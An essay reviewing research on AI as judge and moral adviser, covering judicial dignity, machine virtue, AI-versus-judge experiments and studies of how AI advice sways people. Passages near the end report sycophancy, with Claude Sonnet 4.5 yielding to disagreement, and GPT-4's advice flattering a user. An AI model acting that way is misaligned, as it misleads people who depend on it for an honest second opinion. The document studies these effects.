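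In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) argue that AI could damage a judge's standing, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a machine could have virtue. They distinguish the dignity every human being has, which no technology can reduce, from the social dignity that comes with a role. If a stranger spits near a woman's feet without knowing that she is an appeal judge, he insults her but not her office. Her dignity as a judge depends heavily on giving reasons for her decisions. She could lose it if she relied on a system whose workings nobody could explain, or if she stopped explaining her decisions because the machine had made explanations unnecessary. Tamez and Symons also worry that AI could tie judges to one legal philosophy. They recommend training judges to understand AI and designing systems whose output judges can explain.

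Tamez and Symons admit that it may sometimes be good for a role to lose dignity, so they need to show why judges should keep theirs. The best reason is that explanations help the people being judged. A losing party who knows why she lost can appeal, or can at least see that the court considered her argument.

Ober and Tasioulas, like Afrouzi, want the reasons given for a decision to be the ones that actually produced it. Lex Machina, a program that predicts the results of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, uses information such as the value of the claims and the names of the judge and the parties. A court that used such a program to decide cases might often be right, but it couldn't give the loser an acceptable reason.

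### Virtue that engineers might build

Other researchers think engineers could build at least some of what virtue involves. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke takes a functionalist approach, which defines a trait by what it does rather than what it is made of. For *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), he built simulated agents with adjustable dispositions. They learned from experience, and the program rewarded them for pursuing a goal that stood in for Aristotle's idea of flourishing. They learned to cooperate where selfish behaviour would have ruined a resource they all needed.

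The simulation shows that a program can reproduce parts of Aristotle's theory in a very simple world. The programmer chose the goal, so the simulation doesn't show practical wisdom, which includes seeing which goals are worth having. Constantinescu and Crisp would call the result virtuous behaviour without virtue.

Anthropic is attempting something similar with Claude, a model it offers to the public. In January 2026 it published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to act and why. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and cares more about whether Claude can handle real ethical situations than about its skill in moral theory. This comes close to asking for practical wisdom, but the constitution also includes a few absolute prohibitions.

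Aristotle held that virtue must come from a firm and unchangeable character. Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour is stable without settling whether it feels anything. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and checked whether good behaviour carried over to very different situations. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

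This resembles the difference between a student who understands a subject and one who has memorized past exam papers. The experiments suggest that developers may get more consistent behaviour by teaching a model the reasons for good conduct than by drilling it on examples. But they measured what the models did, so they can't show that a model acted well for the sake of those reasons, as Aristotle requires for virtue.

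Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging evidence from Anthropic, since some methods may work much better than most. But a court or a user can't assume that a model which is honest in familiar conversations will stay honest in unfamiliar ones.

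Human character is also less firm than Aristotle hoped. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson arranged for theology students to walk past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they were late, one in ten offered help, compared with nearly two-thirds of those with time to spare. Claude's behaviour may depend no more on circumstances than theirs did. But people know from long experience that hurry, fear and temptation make others behave worse, and they have had only a few years to learn what has the same effect on language models. A weakness in one model can also affect every court that uses it, while a hurried judge affects only his own cases.

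If engineers built a virtuous machine, Ober and Tasioulas think it would be wrong to use it as a tool. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people have enough reason to carry out a master's plans but not enough to choose good ends for themselves, yet he admitted that observers couldn't tell these people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas take the failure of his defence as a warning against treating any being with human-like reason as a tool. People might therefore have no right to put a machine to work if it were good enough to be a full partner in moral judgement.

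### Whether a partner needs virtue

Even if the sceptics are right about all three claims, a machine could still help people reason. The *Nicomachean Ethics* and volumes of law reports have no moral virtues, but they have helped people judge well. Sparrow compares machines to books to show how little machines can offer, but many people owe a good part of their moral education to books. Ober and Tasioulas approve of AI systems as "intelligent tools, not colleagues", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and want them to assist human judges.

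This reply works well when people can check what the machine gives them. If it tells the judge in the market trader's case that a phone call isn't written notice, he can read the rule, and if it points out that the market office knew why her stall was empty, he can confirm this in the file. Once he has seen that a point is sound, the machine's lack of virtue doesn't make it less sound.

The comparison with a book is less convincing when checking is difficult. Every reader of a book gets the same text, so critics can find its mistakes and warn others. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and may leave out something important or lean towards what the user seems to want. A judge who asks for the best arguments against the trader can't easily tell whether one is missing. He would rely on a human clerk's honesty and diligence to include them all. A machine could do the job without these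 virtues, but only if it were as dependable as a clerk who has them, including in cases nobody has tested. Lindsey's finding is therefore a problem for partnership even if machine virtue is impossible.

The reply fails where an act's value depends partly on who performs it, as with punishment. A fine and a tax may cost someone the same amount, but only the fine expresses condemnation, and a machine that can't hold anyone to account can't condemn. The machine offender in restorative justice poses a similar problem, since it can't feel shame. Sentencing also involves choices that reasons don't settle. Ober and Tasioulas argue that a court can balance justice, mercy and deterrence in more than one acceptable way. If any sentence from nine to fourteen months would be reasonable, somebody still has to choose one and answer for it to the person who serves it.

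Mercy depends even more on who gives it. When Lois Forer sentenced a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun to only 11 months, she was responding to another person's desperation. Ober and Tasioulas say that an identical sentence from a machine would have a different meaning. A merciful judge can think "there but for the grace of God go I", but a machine could never have been in the man's position, as a father who had lost his job. It could shorten his sentence, but he would not be receiving another person's mercy.

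He might well prefer the reduction. Extra months of freedom matter more to most people than the attitude of whoever grants them. Human judges can also be harsh, as the higher court was when it overruled Forer. The argument from mercy is therefore strong when human judges would be about as lenient as the machine, but it weakens the harsher they would be.

A machine could also help a judge be merciful. Forer might have used one to find out how other first offenders had done on day release, or check whether she was more lenient towards defendants who resembled people she knew. The mercy would still have been hers, because she would have considered the man's situation and decided to spare him. If she had only signed a draft that recommended 11 months, he would have received the same sentence from a judge who had hardly thought about him.

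## The case for letting the machine decide

A judge who reviews a machine's draft adds nothing by signing it without thinking, and may make it worse by rewriting it. Some legal scholars conclude that partnership is at best a stage on the way to machine judges. In simulated chess, the weaker partner stopped helping once the gap in skill was large enough. If machines come to judge more consistently, cheaply and impartially than people do, keeping a human in charge will lead to more wrong decisions, which will harm the parties rather than the judges.

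### A contest between opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a writing contest to decide whether a program should serve as a judge. The program and human judges would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of people would compare them. If the program regularly won, and engineers could protect it from hacking, Volokh thinks society should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions would not come from human judgement. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he told an audience at Stanford that it becomes hard to say why anyone should prefer judges who produce "a worse work product".

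Volokh reaches this conclusion by small steps. He begins with courtroom interpreters, then moves on to lawyers who write briefs and staff attorneys who help judges. The first version of the machine attorney writes the opinion as the judge instructs, and the second also proposes the result. The judge then only has to agree or disagree, and if he nearly always agrees, it is hard to see why he is needed.

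Greco would answer that he is there to take responsibility, and Afrouzi would answer that a machine reaches its results in the wrong way. Volokh's contest deliberately excludes both considerations, since the panel sees only the opinions. Someone who has lost a case may reasonably care more about the quality of the ruling than about how its author arrived at it.

Volokh would have the panel judge persuasiveness rather than correctness, because lawyers have no agreed way to establish the correct answer to many legal questions. But a skilled writer can make a bad decision look good. The contest is therefore most reliable where the panel could have spotted a bad decision anyway, and least reliable in hard cases, where people most want to know whether they can trust the machine.

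### Cases that judges have no time for

One argument for letting a machine decide is that human judges can have more cases than they have time for. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. She is now working on an AI decision-maker. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* argues that such a system would always have enough time for its cases, without claiming that it would be infallible.

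Without a machine, many people would get no decision. A tenant whose landlord has kept a $600 deposit will usually give up the claim if a lawyer costs more than that. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for private disputes, and systems like this could make decisions much faster and cheaper. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner suggested that AI could spread in private arbitration before it does in courts.

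This is a strong argument for offering the tenant a machine's decision, but a weaker one for taking away her access to human judges. She could have a quick ruling from the machine and a right to appeal to a person. But governments might stop paying for the appeals, leaving people with small claims only the machine while companies with large claims still had judges. Supporters can reply that people with small claims already get much less of a judge's attention, and sometimes none.

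Predictability is another attraction. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country founded in 2030, when AI interprets legal texts far better than the typical federal judge. Human legislators write the laws, and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them and can give opinions in advance. Kieffaber aims the example at textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law and not their own views about its purpose. He argues that anyone who believes this has to welcome a machine that does it better.

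If people could get a judge's opinion in advance, they would avoid some of the injustices that equity now corrects afterwards. The market trader's brother could have asked Judge.AI whether a phone call was enough, and the trader would have kept her licence. But he would have had to think of asking, and people usually consult a judge only after something has gone wrong. A judge that applies only the words of the rule offers no remedy to someone who didn't ask.

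Textualists can also reject Kieffaber's conclusion. They may want judges to follow the text because legislators are elected and judges are not, but still want a human to apply it, for instance because a constitution gives that power to judges.

In *AI Jurisprudence*, Datzov (2024) sorts judicial work into tiers, with AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated judges, and argues that the right tier depends on the task and the type of case. A court might then automate the calculation of interest on a debt without automating custody disputes. Datzov wants judges themselves to manage the adoption of AI through a framework of "guided discretion". This programme is more cautious than Volokh's or Kieffaber's, and it needs evidence about which tasks machines do better.

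### Moral advice in blind tests

Researchers have compared machines with people as moral advisers by hiding who wrote each answer. The idea comes from the Turing test, which a computer passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a version for conversations about morality. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so they added a comparative version, which a machine passes if people rate its answers at least as highly as a human's.

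Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test with GPT-4 and 286 American adults. The participants read ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. One passage in each pair was by a student and the other by GPT-4. The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but used the first ones GPT-4 produced. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, as participants who did not know that a machine was involved rated its passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', though not more compassionate. It failed the original test, because once participants knew, 80% of them identified the machine's passage more than half the time.

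Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, set a higher standard than undergraduates by comparing GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published between May and August 2023, after OpenAI had finished the version of GPT-4 they tested, so it could not have seen Appiah's answers. They gave it one of his other replies as a model of style and kept the first advice it produced for each dilemma. Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

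| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 |

Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant. The experts' scores are more interesting, because the experts were the most likely to notice bad reasoning and they rated the two almost equally. But there were only 18 experts, and the researchers found them mostly through their own contacts.

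In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-4o. 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas, and found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the two differed on every quality except nuance. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would have given it an advantage that GPT-4 lacked in the earlier experiment.

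People are less keen on such advice when they know where it comes from. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested the same 20 dilemmas and GPT-4 advice on 642 new participants. Those who saw only a dilemma wanted advice from an AI rather than a human expert 27% of the time. Those who saw both pieces of advice preferred the AI's 47% of the time when the sources were shown and 54% when they were hidden. The rise from 27% to 47% may partly reflect a change in the question, since the people who saw the advice had to say which piece was more useful, not whom they would rather ask. Both groups who saw the advice answered the same question, so the difference between 47% and 54% shows that some people rate the same advice lower because a machine wrote it.

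### Appeal and correctness

All these ratings measure how advice strikes a reader, not whether it is right, and the raters were not the people with the problem. One of the 20 dilemmas came from a man whose trust fund paid him $25,000 a month. He had hidden it from his spouse, an overworked doctor, for their entire relationship. Raters had to imagine being him, but they did not have to act on the advice.

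GPT-4's answer to him contains a moral insight, that his silence had denied the doctor an informed choice about whether to work so hard. The answer also includes praise for leaning towards honesty and ends with an appeal to trust in his partner's love. A reader may enjoy the praise and the appeal whether or not they are deserved.

Penn Today reports that Appiah, in emails to Terwiesch, attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch agreed. An average is often useful because it leaves out the anger, vanity or self-interest that distorts one person's view. But it keeps the mistakes that nearly everyone makes, and readers who make them too will rate the advice highly.

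Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that averaging the scores penalizes controversial answers. They suggest that a person might gain more from one answer rated 7 and one rated 1 than from a single answer rated 5, because she can ignore the bad one. They add that OpenAI's training probably made GPT-4 agreeable. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style.

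A better test would examine the model's reasoning, and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) presents one for moral assistants. The model has to work out what an abstract value such as loyalty requires in a particular situation, then check whether the likely consequences of each possible action are consistent with it. Popular open models varied widely in performance but were persistently weak at abductive reasoning, which is finding the interpretation that best makes sense of a situation rather than deducing a conclusion from fixed premises. Aristotle thought people learn something close to this skill from experience. The test left out closed models such as GPT-4o, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is more useful as a method for examining moral advisers than as evidence of how well today's models would perform.

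The ratings refute the claim that machine advice is so obviously hollow that sensible people will notice, but they don't show that anyone should hand over moral decisions to machines. Dillion and colleagues conclude only that people might see language models as valuable complements to human expertise.

### Federal judges against GPT

Law offers a firmer standard, because lawyers agree on what the law requires on some questions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Across the experiment's four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or didn't.

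GPT-4o responded to the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as a judge who simply applies the law should. The human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. With only about eight judges for each version, the result is a rough measure of how judges behave, but the contrast with the model is striking.

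The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and 61 federal judges, and Posner described its results in his April 2026 lecture. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, it concerned a passenger hurt in a traffic accident after a friend offered a ride. The question was which state's law applied. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how much sympathy the parties deserved, and whether the law gave the judge a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might call for the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute.

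GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, while the judges followed it in 52%. If the choice was between only two states' laws, the judges did about as well as chance. That is a serious failing for a party who had relied on the law, and the comparison is the best evidence so far for letting machines decide questions of this kind.

### When judges depart from the law

How much the 52% counts against the judges depends on why they departed from the law, which a score for following the law doesn't show. Some departures were mistakes, since Posner said that judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. In other cases, a judge may have understood what the law required but thought it unfair to the passenger.

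A standard leaves the judge more freedom than a rule does, so deliberate departures from the law should be more common under a standard. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Posner and Saran report that judges followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that many departures were unrelated to that freedom, though with 61 judges the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

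Posner and Saran defend the human judges in the earlier experiment. They call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage with some delight. Posner and Saran also argue that GPT's resemblance to the students counts against it, unless students are better judges than professionals.

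The comparison with students is weaker evidence against the machine than it sounds. Students may follow rules because they lack the experience to know when to bend them, or because they haven't yet picked up professional bad habits. To tell which, we would need evidence on whether experienced judges bend rules in the right cases. A judge's sympathy alone is not such evidence, because a likeable war criminal can still be guilty, and the trader in hospital would have deserved her licence just as much if she had been rude to the judge.

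Posner also explained in his lecture why a language model might be stricter than the judges it learns from. Judges write opinions in which the result follows from the law, and leave out the other considerations that moved them. A model trained on those opinions learns what he calls the "official story". So if judges have often done equity by bending the facts or the rule without admitting it, a model would learn very little about equity from their opinions.

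Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and AI models balance law and justice. In six experiments with short written cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide justly.

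Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but made little difference to the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir prompted them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but they were still far more rigid than people. This is a problem for Volokh's proposal because somebody has to write the machine judge's instructions, and a few words about law or justice affected these models' decisions more than the details of the case did.

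The models' decisions were also much more uniform than people's. Two traders with the same case would nearly always get the same result from a model, but with human judges the result would depend partly on which judge heard the case. Katz and Zamir consider this uniformity generally, but not always, a virtue. If judges disagree about a new kind of case, higher courts can compare their reasons and choose the better ones. A single model used everywhere would produce no such disagreement, and a mistake in it would look like settled law.

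### Skilled advocates and AI judges

A machine that decides clear questions uniformly won't necessarily give stable decisions on hard ones. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups, from small open models to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then acted as judge. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, with the two arguments written by different advocates.

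Because chance decided which advocate argued which side, a judge who looked only at the merits would let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from this. If two advocates meet in $n$ trials and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of them, the judge's persuadability is

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of 0.25. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of trials, depending on the judge. With the large closed models as judges, it won about 60 to 63%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of trials.

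Some of this is proper, because a good argument ought to be able to change a judge's mind. That is why courts hear both sides, and Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge whom nothing could persuade would be a bad one. Human judges presumably favour better advocates too, but the experiment included no human judges, so it can't show whether machines are worse. Legal substance also seems to have mattered. In all eight direct comparisons, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself that hadn't, although most of the differences were small.

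The results on order are harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The worst judge was a small model that had seemed the least persuadable, apparently because it could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one. For the large closed models, the winner changed in 11% to 18% of trials. No party should lose a case because her argument came second. A court could reduce the problem by running every case in both orders and passing it to a human when the results differ.

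The findings also expose a weakness in Volokh's contest. GPT-5.1 won more often than GPT-4o although neither chose its side, so it was more persuasive whatever the merits. Writers in Volokh's contest choose the result as well as the argument, so good judgement would give them some advantage. But a panel might still choose a worse decision because it was better written.

### What a human could still add

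A team can do better than its stronger member only if the two make different mistakes. *Silicon Formalism* found that GPT-5 made no errors in following the law. If following the law is all that counts, any judge who overruled it would have lowered the score.

The comparison changes if the right decision sometimes departs from the rule. Suppose the rule gives a just result in 90 cases out of 100, so a machine that always follows it gets 90 right. A judge who departs from the rule in 48 cases, the rate in *Silicon Formalism*, gets at most 62 right, because even if he catches all ten unjust results, he also departs in 38 cases where the rule was right. To beat the machine while departing that often, he would need to be right in more than half of his departures, so the rule would have to be wrong in at least 25 of the 100 cases.

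But a judge working with a machine need not depart from the rule so often. Suppose he accepts the rule's result unless he can write down why it is unjust in this case. If he rejects it 12 times and is right in eight of them, the team scores 94. Human and machine errors do seem to differ in the way this requires, since the models are rigid but consistent, while people are flexible but make slips. The whole gain depends on judges being able to tell their good departures from their bad ones, which the experiments don't show.

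A court could use the sharp split that Katz and Zamir found by putting each case to a model twice, asking once what the law requires and once what would be just. If the answers agreed, a human would probably have little to add. If they differed, as they should for the trader in hospital, the case would go to a judge. The machine would still miss any injustice that isn't recorded in the file, but judges could spend their time on the cases most likely to need them.

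We can't make a comparable calculation for moral advice, because nobody has scored the advice for correctness. If Appiah is right about the cultural average, a model can correct errors peculiar to one person, such as when the stolen phone's owner mistakes her humiliation for a duty to report the thief. It will be much less help with errors her whole society shares, because it has probably learned them too.

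Suttle and Lillis have some evidence that people and machines respond to different things in an argument. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the same advocates' arguments ranked it last. The graduates also disagreed with each other on 80 of the 180 pairs they read, so they would not have been a reliable check on the AI judges.

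All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of arguments, as the larger models already were. Formalism may persist, since GPT-5 followed the law as strictly in its experiment as GPT-4o had in the earlier one. Better instructions or different training might change that. If a model could weigh law against justice as well as a good judge does, it could supply the main thing a human now adds to the decision itself.

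Human involvement can also make the machine's judgement worse. Suttle and Lillis asked the models to decide cases without any arguments and then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, set up with more time to think, changed its answer in 11% of trials when it was shown only the new argument. When it was also shown its own earlier answer, as it would be in a conversation with someone who disagreed, it changed in 55%. GPT-5.1 showed no such effect. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's changes to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, and think that presenting two opposing sides largely removes it. A judge who argues with a sycophantic model until it agrees with him has not gained a second opinion, and may be more confident in a mistake than if he had decided alone.

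## Whether people keep their own judgement when a machine advises them

Unlike a judge who persuades a model to adopt his view, many people who ask a chatbot what is right have not yet formed a view of their own. They keep their own judgement if they can reject bad advice, know what persuaded them, and can still judge as well as before when they no longer have the machine. Psychologists have tested the first two abilities many times, mostly in sessions lasting a few minutes. The deskilling argument concerns the third, for which there is much less evidence.

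### Inconsistent advice

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

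A week later they showed these answers to American adults, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger. Half the participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the others thought it came from a "moral advisor".

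The advice affected judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of those ChatGPT advised to push the stranger thought this was right, compared with 25% of those it advised not to. When participants thought a moral advisor had written the same words, the figures were 72% and 17%.

The effect on people in general may be smaller. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it removed people who had paid little attention to the advice and were probably influenced least.

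Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many of them must have been right, so the figure alone doesn't show widespread self-deception. Someone who already opposed pushing the stranger, and whom ChatGPT advised not to, would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose 40% of people would favour pushing without advice. Then ChatGPT's advice to push changed the answers of 23% (63 − 40), and its advice not to push changed the answers of 15% (40 − 25), an average of 19%. The average can't be lower than this whatever the starting figure, and it is close to the 20% who didn't say they would have judged the same.

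The better evidence that people misjudge the influence of advice comes from comparing their real judgements with those they thought they would have made without it. Krügel and colleagues worked out these imagined judgements from participants' replies about whether the advice had swayed them. If the people who had been swayed were the ones who said so, the imagined judgements would not have depended on the advice. They did, and in three of the four comparisons the effect was at least as large as on the real judgements. Participants apparently couldn't tell whether the advice had changed their minds. They also thought other people were easier to sway, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

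### Whether reasons matter

People might follow a chatbot's advice because it comes with arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment in May 2023, using the bridge version and two of ChatGPT's earlier answers. Some participants read the whole answer, while others read only the sentence containing the recommendation. The analysis again covered only people who could identify the adviser and the advice, of whom there were 1,269. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

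| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons nor the source of the advice significantly affected whether participants followed it. They found advice with reasons more plausible, though, rating ChatGPT's at 3.95 out of 6 with reasons and 3.29 without.

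Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful choice, and justify following it afterwards. As evidence, they report that people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than did people who followed the same advice from a moral advisor, even though the ChatGPT group thought their advisor had less moral authority. On this view, people who couldn't use the advisor's authority to justify their choice gave more credit to its argument. Another explanation is that the arguments on both sides of the trolley problem are easy to think of, so participants who read a recommendation without reasons supplied the reasons themselves.

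Reasons mattered a good deal in a Russian experiment with 165 people (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*). Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud. Some first heard answers from people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. Others first heard answers from a supposed AI system, which was actually recorded audio in a robotic voice. It gave either only its choice or its choice with a sentence or two about ethical principles. A control group answered without hearing anyone. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people think is right.

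The AI that gave reasons produced much more conformity than the AI that didn't, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations, and had about as much influence as the group of people. But participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately 56% of the time in the group condition, compared with under 3% in the AI conditions. Venerina and colleagues conclude that participants went along with the group in public without changing their minds, but that the AI that gave reasons changed their actual views, perhaps lastingly.

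The matching answers suggest that people meant what they said to the AI. They don't show that the change lasted, because nobody asked the participants again later. Each group also had only about 40 people. The paper describes the scripted answers as based on moral rules, yet credits the AI's reasoning with making people more utilitarian, so it is unclear which way their views changed.

These results are compatible if reasons matter mainly when advice is surprising. Krügel and colleagues' adviser gave advice only once and took one of two positions that philosophers have defended for decades, so participants had no reason to think it was malfunctioning. The Russian participants repeatedly heard a machine give strange answers. When it gave no reasons, some of them said in interviews that it was soulless or hadn't finished its training. Adding a sentence about minimizing harm was apparently enough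 to make the same answers seem considered.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, complicates this explanation. In its first study, 1,168 people, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas with either no advice or advice and an explanation from an AI or a human expert. Advice to respect a moral rule raised the odds of doing so by 75% when it came from the AI and 78% when it came from the human. For a typical participant and dilemma, the probability rose from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no significant effect from either source, although Krügel and colleagues had persuaded a majority to push the stranger with one short recommendation. The difference may come from the participants, the choice of dilemmas, or the exclusion of inattentive readers. An experiment that varied both the reasons and the strangeness of the advice within the same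 dilemmas could separate these explanations.

Wolff's three later studies covered everyday problems, conflicting advice from an AI and a human, and advice given to people who had already decided. These people often changed their first decision when the advice opposed it, so forming a view beforehand only partly protects a person's own judgement. In all four studies, the AI and the human were about equally persuasive.

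This equality counts against the idea that machines have special power over people's moral views. But many more people now consult the same adviser. A friend who changes her mind about utilitarianism affects a few people's decisions. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and a change like that reaches every user who asks.

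Advice also affects behaviour when money is at stake. This matters because imaginary trolleys may be a poor guide to real conduct, since nobody loses anything by giving a thoughtless answer. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites earlier work in which people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. In the paper's own experiment, participants could give up some of their money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished selfishness less if the person had received selfish advice, whether from an AI or a human. This is a difficulty for Yang's hope that responsibility will keep people attentive to machine advice, because people who follow bad advice seem to be punished less.

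### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in the trolley experiments had to take a side. In ordinary life, people can also admit that they don't know, then wait, ask someone else or find out more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know when a machine offers an answer.

In five experiments, researchers asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible use of a reliable source. Participants didn't know the model was unreliable. The table shows how often participants declined to answer when no money was at stake.

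| Experiment | Participants | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| Same, without confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The participants with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. Over the last three experiments, they answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without AI, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

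In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues expected the money to make people say "I don't know" more often, but to have less effect when AI was available. Instead, the effect was modest and about the same with AI as without. In the fourth experiment, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. People with money at stake also asked the AI less often and got more answers right. Still, the rates in that experiment imply that those with AI lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

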